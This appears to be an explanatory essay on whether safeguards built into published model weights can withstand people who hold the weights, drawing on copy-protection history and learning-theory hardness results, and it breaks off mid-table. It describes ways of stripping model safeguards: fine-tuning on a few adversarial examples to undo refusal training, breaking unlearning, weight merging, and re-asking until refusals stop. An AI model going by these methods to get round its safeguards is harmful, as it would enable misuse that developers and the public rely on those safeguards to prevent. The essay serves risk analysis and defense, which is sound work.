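# Can a Model's Safeguards Withstand Someone Who Holds Its Weights?

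## What holding the weights allows, and what the question asks

A large language model is a program that produces text by doing arithmetic on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest published models have about a trillion of them. The code that does the arithmetic is short, and free versions are common. A model that can write working software differs from one that produces gibberish almost entirely in the values of its weights, so a person with a full copy of the weights has, for most purposes, the model.

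Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. Both usually train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, but someone who holds the weights can try to undo that training in private and take as long as they like. The question of whether a safeguard built into the weights could stop such a person, even in principle, has several possible meanings, and the answer depends a good deal on which one is intended.

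### Weights, training and fine-tuning

The weights of a new model start out as random numbers. The developer's training program feeds in a passage of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment (a token), and a formula scores how far off the prediction was. Researchers call this score the loss. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves each weight slightly that way. For a single weight w the step is

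new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. This long first phase is pretraining, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during it.

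Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It uses the same update rule as the earlier training, regardless of who runs it or why. A developer fine-tunes a model on examples of helpful answers, and a law firm might fine-tune it on contracts. A weight holder (anyone who has a full copy of the weights and can do whatever they choose with it) can fine-tune the model on answers to exactly the requests that the developer trained it to refuse.

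Fine-tuning also costs far less than pretraining. One popular technique, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers, so a single machine is often enough. The very largest models still take substantial compute and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the Chinese AI governance group Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai.

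Someone who holds a model's weights can do more than train it. Tse and colleagues list other methods, including editing particular weights, deleting some of them (pruning), merging the model with another, and steering it by altering its internal signals while it runs. A safeguard has to withstand training and all of these other methods.

### Behind an interface and on one's own machine

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines closed-weight models as those whose parameters are private and which users reach only through an interface that the developer controls. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", but as Tse and colleagues observe, most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline.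 Someone who holds the weights therefore usually has the finished model but not what was used to train it.

When someone uses a closed model, every request passes through the company's computers. The company can screen requests and answers with a classifier, a second model trained to spot dangerous content. It can also keep logs, close accounts and patch a weakness soon after someone finds it. All of this requires control over access, which the company permanently gives up when it publishes the weights, because no one can recall the copies.

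A developer can still ship a filter model, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, with the weights, and a business that wants a well-behaved chatbot has good reason to use it. But the filter is a separate program that the user's software calls to check the model's output, so a user who doesn't want the check can delete that call. Casper and colleagues describe such tools as valuable to release and trivial to disable. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) adds that such filters do nothing to prevent changes to the weights. "Safeguard" here therefore means only a property built into the weights themselves that is meant to keep a harmful capability out of reach. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model.

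The line between closed and open models is not sharp, because several companies sell fine-tuning on models whose weights they keep private. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten adversarially designed examples compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20 in fees. The same attack worked on the open-weight Llama 2. The paper concludes that restricting the distribution of weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. That seems right, but a company selling fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data, test the resulting model and withdraw the service. Someone fine-tuning the weights on their own hardware faces none of these obstacles.

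### Declining to answer and lacking the answer

Most safeguards in use today make a model decline harmful requests. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of polite refusals to such requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of the underlying knowledge intact. When AISI gave hacking exercises to DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, the model occasionally refused, mainly on tasks that involved taking software apart to see how it works. The testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, without changing the weights. AISI judges that refusal training is often easy to reverse with access to the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, and the worry is about highly motivated malicious actors.

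Another kind of safeguard keeps the model from learning dangerous knowledge. The main technique is pretraining data filtering, which removes material on a dangerous subject before the model is first trained. A weight holder who wants the capability then has to find the missing material and train the model on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining did.

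Filtering appeals to Tse and colleagues because no downstream user can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. That is true, but a user can still supply the missing facts by fine-tuning the model on them or pasting documents into the prompt. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it.

It can be hard to tell from a model's answers which kind of safeguard it has. If a model gives useless answers to every question about a particular toxin, it may lack the facts, or it may still contain them in a form its usual way of answering no longer reaches. "Unlearning" methods, which try to erase a subject from a trained model, have repeatedly turned out to leave the facts in the model. Tse and colleagues report that attackers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples,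 which cannot have taught the model anything about the erased subject. Asking a safeguarded model questions is therefore a weak test, and it is better to measure how much effort it takes to make the model answer.

### Recovery cost, rebuild cost and attacker budget

The recovery cost of a safeguard is the compute, data, skilled labor or time a weight holder needs to obtain the blocked capability, starting from the safeguarded weights. Because an attacker can choose the method, the recovery cost is what the least demanding working method requires. If a safeguard withstands a month of fine-tuning but fails against a ten-minute edit, its recovery cost is those ten minutes plus whatever it took to discover the edit.

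The rebuild cost is what it takes to obtain the same capability without using the safeguarded weights. An attacker might train a new model from scratch, hire experts, or download a different open-weight model without the safeguard. A weight holder can always take one of these routes instead, so the recovery cost can never exceed the rebuild cost. The best conceivable safeguard would make the two costs equal, and the published weights would then give an attacker no head start. Tse and colleagues describe the goal of tamper-resistant training similarly, as making removal more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

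The rebuild cost also indicates how much risk a given release adds. Tse and colleagues argue that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates a capability that is already cheap to get elsewhere. By the same reasoning, even a strong safeguard on that capability protects very little. The rebuild cost of most capabilities falls over time as compute gets cheaper and other developers publish models.

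The attacker budget is the compute, data, skill and time that an analyst assumes an attacker to have. A sum of money alone does not describe it well. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor:

- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks and ready-made tools;
- skilled developers, with a single machine and public fine-tuning software;
- professional teams, with the engineering capacity to retrain or edit the whole model;
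- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and compute are comparable to those of the company that built it.

A professional team can strip a safeguard and post the altered model online, after which an ordinary user only needs to download it. Because the work of removal has to be done only once, this is a serious problem for any safeguard that works by being hard to remove.

### Three versions of the question

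"Can a safeguard withstand someone who holds the weights?" can mean any of the following:

1. Can it hold against every attacker, whatever the budget and whatever the method?
2. Can it hold against every attacker below a stated budget, using any method at all, including methods that no one has yet invented?
3. Can it hold against one known method, such as fine-tuning on a particular dataset for a particular number of steps?

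Casper and colleagues consider the first version hopeless because, they argue, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think practical techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". That answers the second version, but it has no definite meaning until someone specifies how onerous the fine-tuning must be, and for whom.

The difference between the second version and the third is easy to overlook. A successful attack in an experiment puts an upper limit on the resources needed to recover the capability, but a failed attack does not set a lower limit, because a less demanding method may exist that the experimenters did not think of. The Singapore Consensus reports that leading tamper-resistant unlearning methods, once other researchers attacked them, withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is a low upper limit.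 Many failed attacks by capable people with good incentives would be some evidence for the second version, but no number of them would strictly establish it. That would take an argument that covers all methods, either a proof or a hardness assumption of the kind cryptographers use, which is an unproved but well-tested belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem.

In an invented example, a developer publishes a model that is good at chemistry, having filtered its training data so that the model cannot plan the synthesis of one banned compound. Building an equivalent model without the filter would cost $30 million. A national laboratory has its chemists write training material, fine-tunes the model for three months, and gets the capability for $2 million, so the safeguard fails the first test. Two skilled programmers have a rented machine and $20,000, and no method would get them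 the capability for that sum. The safeguard still passes the second test against every attacker with a budget of $20,000.

Suppose instead that a student discovers that averaging the model's weights with those of a related public model restores the capability for $500. The filtering must have been less thorough than the developer believed. The developer's report that the model withstood standard fine-tuning is still accurate, so the safeguard still passes the third test, but it now fails the second at $20,000. The weights have not changed, so from the day of release, recovery cost far less than anyone thought. The developer wrongly assumed that a result about one method applied to all of them.

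If, in the version without the student, the national laboratory posts its altered copy online, the two programmers can download what they could not have made. A useful claim about a safeguard therefore needs a length of time as well as a budget. Durability here means the attacker budget, and the length of time after release, up to which a safeguard holds.

Capabilities currently reach downloadable weights months after they first appear in a closed model. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a general capability score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026). The lag looks longer for hacking ability, at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. The open-weight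 model in that comparison was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that it can build complete software exploits on its own. The same ability had led Anthropic to limit the release of its own Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its account of Z.ai's safeguards calls for some caution. The lag may also grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, many of them open-weight, as their developers lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

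## Lessons from secure chips and copy protection since the 1980s

Long before anyone published a model's weights, banks, pay-television companies and film studios had to hand secrets to people they did not trust. A bank's machines need keys that the bank's own programmers must not learn, and a pay-television card contains a key that its owner might want to share. Engineers have built devices to protect such secrets since the 1980s, and attackers have been breaking them for about as long. We therefore have a fairly long record of which devices resisted attack and for how long.

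### Keys that disappear when someone opens the box

These devices usually protect a cryptographic key, a short string of digits that unlocks encrypted data. The data is unreadable without the key, so destroying the key before an attacker extracts it keeps the data secret.

*Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes an early example, the module in which banks generated and checked customers' PINs. It was a safe with a small computer inside. Opening the lid cut the power to the memory, which erased the keys. A service engineer could have disabled this mechanism on one visit and taken the keys on the next, but banks kept the modules in a supervised computer room and did not worry much about this attack.

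Smartcards are used unsupervised. IBM developed a processor called µABYSS in the 1980s for harder conditions. Its designers wrapped the circuit board and its battery in four layers of very fine wire and set them in hard epoxy. An intruder would struggle to get through without disturbing the wire and setting off an alarm, which the battery kept working when the machine had no other power.

The US government's standard for such devices, FIPS 140, has four levels. For physical protection, level 1 requires little more than ordinary production-grade parts, and level 2 requires seals or coatings that show signs of tampering. A level 3 device must also erase its keys if someone opens a cover or door. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, plus protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures. A buyer learns from the level which mechanisms a laboratory has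 checked, but not how much money or time an attacker would need to defeat them.

Sensitive alarms also cause trouble for honest users. Anderson and Kuhn mention a family of smartcards with a detector for suspicious operating conditions. The detector gave so many false alarms in normal use that the cards' operating system stopped relying on it.

### What it cost to break in

In 1991 Abraham and others at IBM sorted attackers into three classes, which Anderson and Kuhn quote:

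- Class I, clever outsiders, are often very intelligent but know little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit a weakness that already exists.
- Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have specialized training, some understanding of the system's parts and good instruments.
- Class III, funded organizations, can assemble teams of specialists, design new attacks and use the best tools available.

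Tse and colleagues' four types of attacker on open-weight models roughly match these classes, with ordinary users added at the bottom. In 1996 the best commercial device did not stop even a class I attacker. The device was the Dallas DS5002FP, a chip for payment terminals and pay-television systems, from a series that a European signals agency had described as the most secure processors on general sale. Kuhn extracted all the secrets of some pay-television systems that used it, with an ordinary PC, about $300 of other equipment and less than three months in a student laboratory.

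The chip had a self-destruct mechanism, and one version had a special coating against probes. Neither stopped Kuhn's attack, because it did not depend on a physical weakness or a weakness in the cipher. The designers had defended against the attacks they expected. In the terms used for models, they had estimated the cost of the methods they knew about, but the recovery cost was far lower.

The price of equipment is also a poor guide to how much money an attacker needs. Some pay-television pirates used chip-editing machines that cost several million dollars, but an attacker with little money could rent time on one from a semiconductor company. Someone who wants to fine-tune a large model can likewise rent computers.

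Anderson and Kuhn used nuclear weapons, where money is hardly a constraint, as their example of defense against class III opponents. American designers considered code locks sufficient only if they could bury the locks in the core of a large, complex weapon. They put simpler weapons in containers with sensors. Both arrangements included ways of wrecking the weapon if a thief got inside, and armed forces guarded the weapons as well. Tests of one control device showed that its self-destruction, meant to erase the keys, left chip fragments a millimeter across, so programmers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimeter apart.

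A senior official at a military agency who read a draft of Anderson and Kuhn's paper agreed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that designers can at most "impose cost and delay". Chips have improved a great deal since 1996 and the paper's prices are out of date, but its main advice does not depend on them. Anderson and Kuhn thought a prudent engineer should assume that attackers will break some devices and should keep this from being a disaster for the whole system, for instance by limiting the secrets that all devices share.

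### One break serves everyone

A film studio can't easily follow that advice, because every disc contains the same film. In 2002 four researchers at Microsoft, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, worked out what follows from this. They made three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will be able to copy any object that a company distributes widely.
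2. Users will copy objects if they can and if the objects interest them.
3. Fast connections link the users to each other.

They used "darknet" to mean the networks through which people then share the copies. One expert who defeats the protection supplies everyone else, so the skill of the average customer hardly matters. Biddle and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of break. In one, which they called "break-once, break everywhere", the knowledge gained from breaking one player opens every other player of the same type. The scrambling system on DVDs had this weakness, and the code that defeated it circulated on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts, although American law in principle made developing such code a crime. In the other, the break opens only that one player, but any film it could show still leaks.

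As Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology policy blog, summarized the argument, copy protection must be perfect because once file sharing is widespread, a single uncontained copy lets anyone infringe the copyright. Biddle and colleagues were a little more guarded. They wrote that even sophisticated protection would be useless if a network delivered every file to every interested person instantly, but that even weak protection would work very well if people shared only within isolated circles of friends. Real networks fall between these extremes, so the speed of copying matters, and courts can affect it. Legal action had already closed central music servers and crippled Napster, a file-sharing service that depended on a central index.

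Studios also tried to make protection renewable, so that a break would not last. Blu-ray discs use a system called AACS, in which players have their own sets of keys and each disc carries a block of data that any approved player can use to unlock the film. If someone publishes a player's keys, the licensing body can leave that player out of the block on later discs. It did this in 2007, after keys had leaked from software players. Attackers had the replacement key about a week before the first discs using it went on sale.

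Even a successful renewal of the copy protection protects only new discs. Someone who has an old disc and the old key can still copy the film. Pay-television companies have an advantage because they control a live broadcast and can change its keys every few seconds.

### Hiding a key in ordinary software

Payment apps and software film players often have no special chip to protect their keys, so their makers turn to white-box cryptography, the attempt to hide the key in an encryption program from someone who can read and run all of its code. Such an attacker is in nearly the same position as someone who holds a model's weights. Theoretical work on obfuscation examines when this kind of hiding is possible at all, and there is also some evidence from practice.

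In the WhibOx contests, which began in 2017, designers submit programs containing a hidden key, and anyone else can try to extract it. The organizers scored each program by the square of the time it stayed unbroken. In 2017 attackers broke all 94 entries. Only 13 lasted more than a day, and the best, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko, lasted 28 days.

Those programs used AES with a 128-bit key. There is no known practical way to recover such a key from the encrypted messages alone, but attackers who had the program took up to four weeks, and less than a day for most entries.

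Results from later contests suggest that 2017 was probably not unusual. Researchers eventually broke the three winning entries of 2019. In 2021 the organizers switched to digital signature keys, and no entry survived more than two days. The 2024 contest used the signature problem again (WhibOx, 2024). Commercial products may last longer than contest entries, because their makers keep the designs secret and can ship updates. A developer who publishes a model along with a paper explaining its safeguard has neither advantage.

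### What a few weeks of protection earned

So far this record looks bad for anyone who needs permanent protection, but game publishers mostly need it soon after release, when a new game earns much of its money. Since 2014, many publishers have paid for Denuvo, a protection system from Irdeto, to get through that period. For years crackers had to defeat it one game at a time, which people considered difficult or close to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware.

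William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina estimated what the delay was worth in a 2024 study in *Entertainment Computing*. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he looked at 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Most publishers do not disclose sales, so in place of sales figures he used the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players.

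Crackers might target the most popular games first, which would make a comparison of cracked and uncracked games misleading. Volckmann looked for traits that predicted an early crack and found none. The traits he tried included price and user ratings, according to heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. He therefore treated the date of a crack as close to random, as TechSpot explains, and used this to estimate the crack's effect.

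The loss depended heavily on the date. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives these estimates:

| When the crack appeared | Estimated loss of the game's total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | about 20% |
| Six weeks after release | about 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | close to zero |

KitGuru adds that a crack reduced revenue by about 19% in each week that it was available. If that proportion stays roughly constant, the table follows from simple arithmetic:

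loss of total revenue ≈ 0.19 × share of revenue still to come

A crack in the release week affects nearly all sales, so the loss is close to 19% of revenue. A crack after six weeks causes a 5% loss, which implies that only about a quarter of the revenue was still to come (0.05 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.26). On this reading, later cracks cause smaller losses because fewer sales remain, not because the cracks are less effective.

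TechSpot puts the average benefit of Denuvo in the sample at about 15% of total revenue, even though the protection might last only a few months. This is evidence against the view that copy protection has to be perfect to be worth having. But every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study measures the harm from a crack and leaves out customers who refused to buy a game because of Denuvo. Biddle and colleagues had predicted that such customers would matter so much that a vendor would probably earn more from unprotected files. Volckmann saw little justification for keeping Denuvo beyond three months, partly because players dislike it.

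Then the delay before a game was cracked got much shorter. *Denuvo may have reached the end* (Maruccia) reports that by spring 2026 people had cracked or bypassed every known PC game with Denuvo, apart from a few virtual-reality titles. The change came from a general method of bypassing the checks, which worked on one game after another. *Denuvo cracked* (Fontana, 2026) reports that the protection on *Pragmata* was defeated before the game's official release, and argues that this removes the case for temporary protection. However, the bypass required users to turn off important security features on their own computers, which presumably deterred some of them.

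Irdeto promised countermeasures, and in September VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported that the company was also suing the cracker known as Voices38. Two months later, Voices38 had cracked *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after its PC release, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*. The game had by then sold more than 4 million copies across platforms.

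Denuvo's failure may matter more for model safeguards than the revenue figures. In 2022 a publisher could reasonably expect some weeks of protection, based on eight years of data. But that data reflected the methods crackers had been using, and there was no sign in it of a method that would work on almost every game.

### How far published weights resemble a chip or a film

The comparison with models depends on the safeguard. A secure chip hides a key that is separate from the data it unlocks. A model with refusal training has no such key, and its dangerous knowledge is in the same weights that the user needs for every other purpose. Because the user has all of those weights, the model is more like a film, which has to appear on the customer's screen at some point. If dangerous material was thoroughly filtered out of the training data, the model has no hidden knowledge to find. Film studios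 could not leave the secret out in this way, because they wanted paying customers to see the film. The history of copy protection therefore seems a fair guide to refusal training, but it is probably too pessimistic a guide to filtered models.

Some secure chips erase their keys when they detect tampering, but this defense does not carry over to model weights. It needs a battery, sensors and a key that exists in only one place, and a file has none of these. An attacker can keep a spare copy of the file and start again after any failure.

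A developer also cannot renew the protection on weights that people have already downloaded. It can publish a better-protected version, but the old weights stay in circulation, as the studios' old discs did in 2007. The developer is slightly worse off than the studios, because someone who wants this year's film needs this year's disc, while last year's model may be good enough for a harmful purpose.

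The darknet argument that one break can serve everyone fits published weights well. Size is some obstacle, because a model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte. But the numbers that LoRA adds take up far less space, and anyone who has the original model can apply them. Hosting sites can take down altered models, much as courts closed the central music servers, and this would probably keep many casual users from getting them. Takedowns would do less to stop a determined group, which needs only one copy from anywhere.

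The Denuvo result depends on the last point of comparison, whether the protected thing loses value with time. A game does so within about twelve weeks, but instructions for making a pathogen are as useful to an attacker in the second year as in the first. Delay can still help, because people can use the time to fix vulnerable software or prepare medical defenses, and because the rebuild cost is falling anyway. How much delay would be useful depends on the harm, and twelve weeks has no special significance. A publisher also cares about average losses over many customers and can tolerate losing 5%, whereas with some capabilities a single successful attacker could do most of the damage.

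### Weights that stay sealed in hardware

A developer can also let customers run a model on their own premises without giving them readable weights, using a technique usually called confidential computing. The developer encrypts the weights before shipping them. A processor in the customer's machine contains keys that the customer can't read, and it produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software it is running. If the software is the approved version, the developer's server sends the decryption key to the processor, and the weights become readable only inside a protected part of the machine.

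This differs from an open-weight release because the customer is not a weight holder. The developer keeps much of the control it has over a closed model, and can refuse to send the key next time. The customer can keep sensitive data in-house but gives up most of the benefits of open weights, including the freedom to inspect and change the model.

By 2025 server processors from Intel and AMD and data-center chips from Nvidia all offered some version of this protection. In January 2026 Nvidia announced Vera Rubin NVL72, which it described as the first system to extend the protection across a whole rack of processors. The protection was weaker against someone with physical access. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack, TEE.fail, that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel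 and AMD machines. They showed that this also undermined the guarantees of Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections.

That position is reasonable when the machine is in a guarded data center, where the operator supervises it as a bank supervises its computer room, but much less so when the machine belongs to the person the developer is worried about. Anderson and Kuhn's advice to limit the damage from any one break is also hard to apply, since every machine would contain the same weights. If someone extracted the weights from one machine and posted them online, the sealed model would become an open-weight one.

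## Functions that are hard to learn: results from 1984 to 2022

A safeguard in published weights has to withstand further training, among other attacks. A developer might hope to build a network in which learning a forbidden subject is as hard as breaking a good cipher, which resists any program run by someone who lacks the key. This hope has some basis, because computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are about that hard to learn.

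### What it means for a function to be learnable

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defined learning mathematically. The learner sees examples of an unknown rule that answers yes or no to every input. Valiant called a class of rules learnable if a single procedure works for every rule in the class, whatever probability distribution the examples come from. The procedure must, with high probability, find a program that is almost always right, in a feasible number of steps.

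"Feasible" here means polynomial: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. A procedure that needs 2ⁿ steps does not qualify, since every extra bit of input doubles the work. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives the form of the definition that most researchers now use, "probably approximately correct" learning:

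Pr[error(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here h is the program the learner produces, error(h) is the share of new inputs h gets wrong, ε is the error we will accept, and δ is the chance of failing because of an unlucky sample.

Some classes of functions are easy to learn. For example, if the function outputs "yes" only when all of certain conditions hold, the learner can start with every possible condition and cross out each one that a "yes" example violates. A class is hard to learn if every efficient procedure fails on at least some of its functions, though others in the class may still be easy.

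### Ciphers as unlearnable functions

Valiant noticed that cryptographers already had good candidates for classes of functions that are hard to learn. If a cipher stays secure even against an opponent who can choose messages and see their encryptions, then the opponent can't efficiently learn the cipher, that is, work out a program that imitates it.

In 1986 Goldreich and colleagues gave this a more rigorous basis with pseudorandom functions. Such a function has a short secret key and is quick to compute, but no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. Suppose an efficient learner could study many inputs and outputs and then predict the output for a new input with 60% accuracy. On a table of real coin flips, the same learner could do no better than 50%, because the flips it has studied carry no information about the next one. Its accuracy would therefore distinguish the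 function from coin flips, which by assumption no efficient test can do, so no such learner exists.

Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, looked for much simpler functions with the same property. They treated an eavesdropper as a learning algorithm. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages to her and keeps the decryption key private. An eavesdropper can use the public program to encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each encrypted message paired with its original is a training example for the decryption function. If she could learn that function from these examples, she could read messages sent to Alice.

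The RSA cryptosystem works this way. In a small example, the public rule is to cube the message and take the remainder after dividing by 33, so the messages 4, 5 and 6 become 31, 26 and 18. The learner must say whether the original message was odd or even, so its examples are (31, even), (26, odd) and (18, even). Alice's secret shortcut for recovering the message is to raise the encrypted number to the seventh power and again take the remainder after dividing by 33. When the divisor is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to recover the message without her secret. Predicting whether the message is odd or even with slightly better accuracy than chance is as hard as recovering the whole message.

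Kearns and Valiant then put some of the intermediate arithmetic into the examples themselves, so that even a very simple function could finish the decryption. They concluded that an efficient learner for Boolean formulas, for finite automata, or for threshold circuits of constant depth (a simplified kind of neural network) would break RSA. Letting the learner choose its own inputs does not rescue it in the case of formulas and threshold circuits, as Angluin and Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*

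Unlike a record of failed attacks, these proofs cover every efficient method, including those nobody has invented yet. But each proof depends on an unproven hardness assumption, such as that breaking RSA is hard. It would be better to rely only on P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* mentions several known barriers to this.

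### A secret in 100 bits

A simpler function, the parity function, shows how much the difficulty of learning depends on the method. Each input is a string of 100 random bits. Someone secretly picks a subset of the 100 positions, and the label is 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd and 0 if it is even. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible subsets.

A learner might try to find the subset from statistics. In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced, the learner queries the average of some property over all labeled examples, such as how often the first bit is 1 and the label is odd, and never sees individual examples. Each answer is accurate to within a tolerance τ. Much of machine learning works roughly like this. Gradient descent, the usual name for the weight updates in pretraining and fine-tuning, relies on an average over examples, and *Poly-time universality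 and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that gradient methods with approximate gradients fall within the statistical-query model.

Parity defeats them because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that is wrong about one position looks no better than a guess that is wrong about fifty, so the learner gets no sign that it is getting warmer. One query can be noticeably correlated with at most 1/τ² of the candidates, so an answer of "no correlation" rules out only that many. Reyzin gives the full bound for n input bits:

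number of queries ≥ (2ⁿ × τ² − 1) / 2

For 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, this comes to about 6 × 10²³ queries, which would take 20 million years at a billion queries a second. Greater precision does not help much. The bound matters until the tolerance shrinks to about 2⁻⁵⁰, and estimating an average that precisely takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ examples.

Yet anyone who looks at the individual examples can find the secret almost at once. Take three bits instead of 100, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for positions in the secret subset and 0 for the others. Three examples give three equations, in which 1 + 1 counts as 0:

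- input 110, label 1: s₁ + s₂ = 1
- input 011, label 1: s₂ + s₃ = 1
- input 111, label 0: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first and last equations gives s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the secret positions are 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the method students learn for solving simultaneous equations. With 100 unknowns, it needs about 100 examples, plus a few extra because random examples sometimes repeat information. A laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

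So parity is practically impossible to learn with one large family of methods and trivial to learn with another. A developer who tested a parity-like safeguard only by fine-tuning could run the test for years without finding the weakness.

### Adding noise

Now suppose that a quarter of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. Elimination works by adding examples together, and the errors add up too. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, give the error rate for a sum of s labels:

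error rate = 1/2 − (1/2)^(s+1)

A single label is wrong 25% of the time, and the sum of two labels is wrong 37.5% of the time. With 100 unknowns, elimination typically adds together about 50 examples to get each answer, and the error rate of such a sum differs from 50% by less than one part in a quadrillion.

Blum and colleagues found a better method, which uses far more examples but adds only a few together at a time. It splits each input into blocks, finds pairs of examples that match on one block, and adds each pair so that the block becomes all zeros. After a few rounds, some sums have a single 1 left, and their labels give a weak hint about one bit of the secret. Repeating the process turns the hint into a reliable answer.

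The running time is 2^O(n/log n), where O(...) hides a constant factor. This grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but faster than any polynomial. Reyzin reports that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm exists for the general problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still treats noisy parity as a central benchmark. Cryptographers build on a closely related problem called learning with errors, which replaces bits with larger numbers.

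With noise, the claim of hardness covers all known methods, not just the statistical ones, but it becomes an assumption rather than a theorem. The length of the secret also matters. For 100 bits and 25% noise, a rough calculation from the method of Blum and colleagues, with four blocks of 25 bits, gives around 10¹⁴ examples to recover one bit. A well-equipped attacker could process that many, so a real cipher would need a longer secret. "No polynomial algorithm" describes how the required computation grows with the length of the secret, and does not by itself establish how much computation an attacker would need at any particular length.

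### Small neural networks

Parities and ciphers look nothing like a language model, so researchers have also asked whether neural networks themselves can be hard to learn. In these studies, a hidden network labels the examples and the learner tries to predict the labels. The learner does not have to use a network of the same shape.

Klivans and Sherstov (2009), in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, proved that an efficient algorithm for learning networks with two layers of simple threshold units could be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Problems of this type, such as finding the shortest step between two grid points, seem to be very hard. The proof uses lattice-based cryptosystems. However, it allows the inputs to come from whatever distribution makes learning difficult.

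Later work drew inputs from a much more natural source, the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) builds a family of networks with one hidden layer, in which only a small secret subset of the n inputs matters. As with parities, networks that depend on different subsets are uncorrelated. Learning a network with m hidden units takes a number of queries that grows like n raised to a multiple of log m, which exceeds every fixed power of n as the network grows.

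Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi showed in 2021 how to turn a hard function of bits into a hard function of Gaussian inputs. The hidden network converts each number into a bit according to its sign, then applies the original function. A network can't compute the sign exactly for numbers close to zero, so the hidden network outputs zero whenever any input falls in that range. Their construction needed three hidden layers. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to two.

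The results differ in which learners they cover:

| Year | Hidden network | Learners covered | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Two layers of threshold units, inputs chosen to be difficult | Every efficient algorithm | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| 2020 | One hidden layer, Gaussian inputs | Gradient descent on the usual loss formulas; for yes-or-no labels, every statistical-query algorithm | None |
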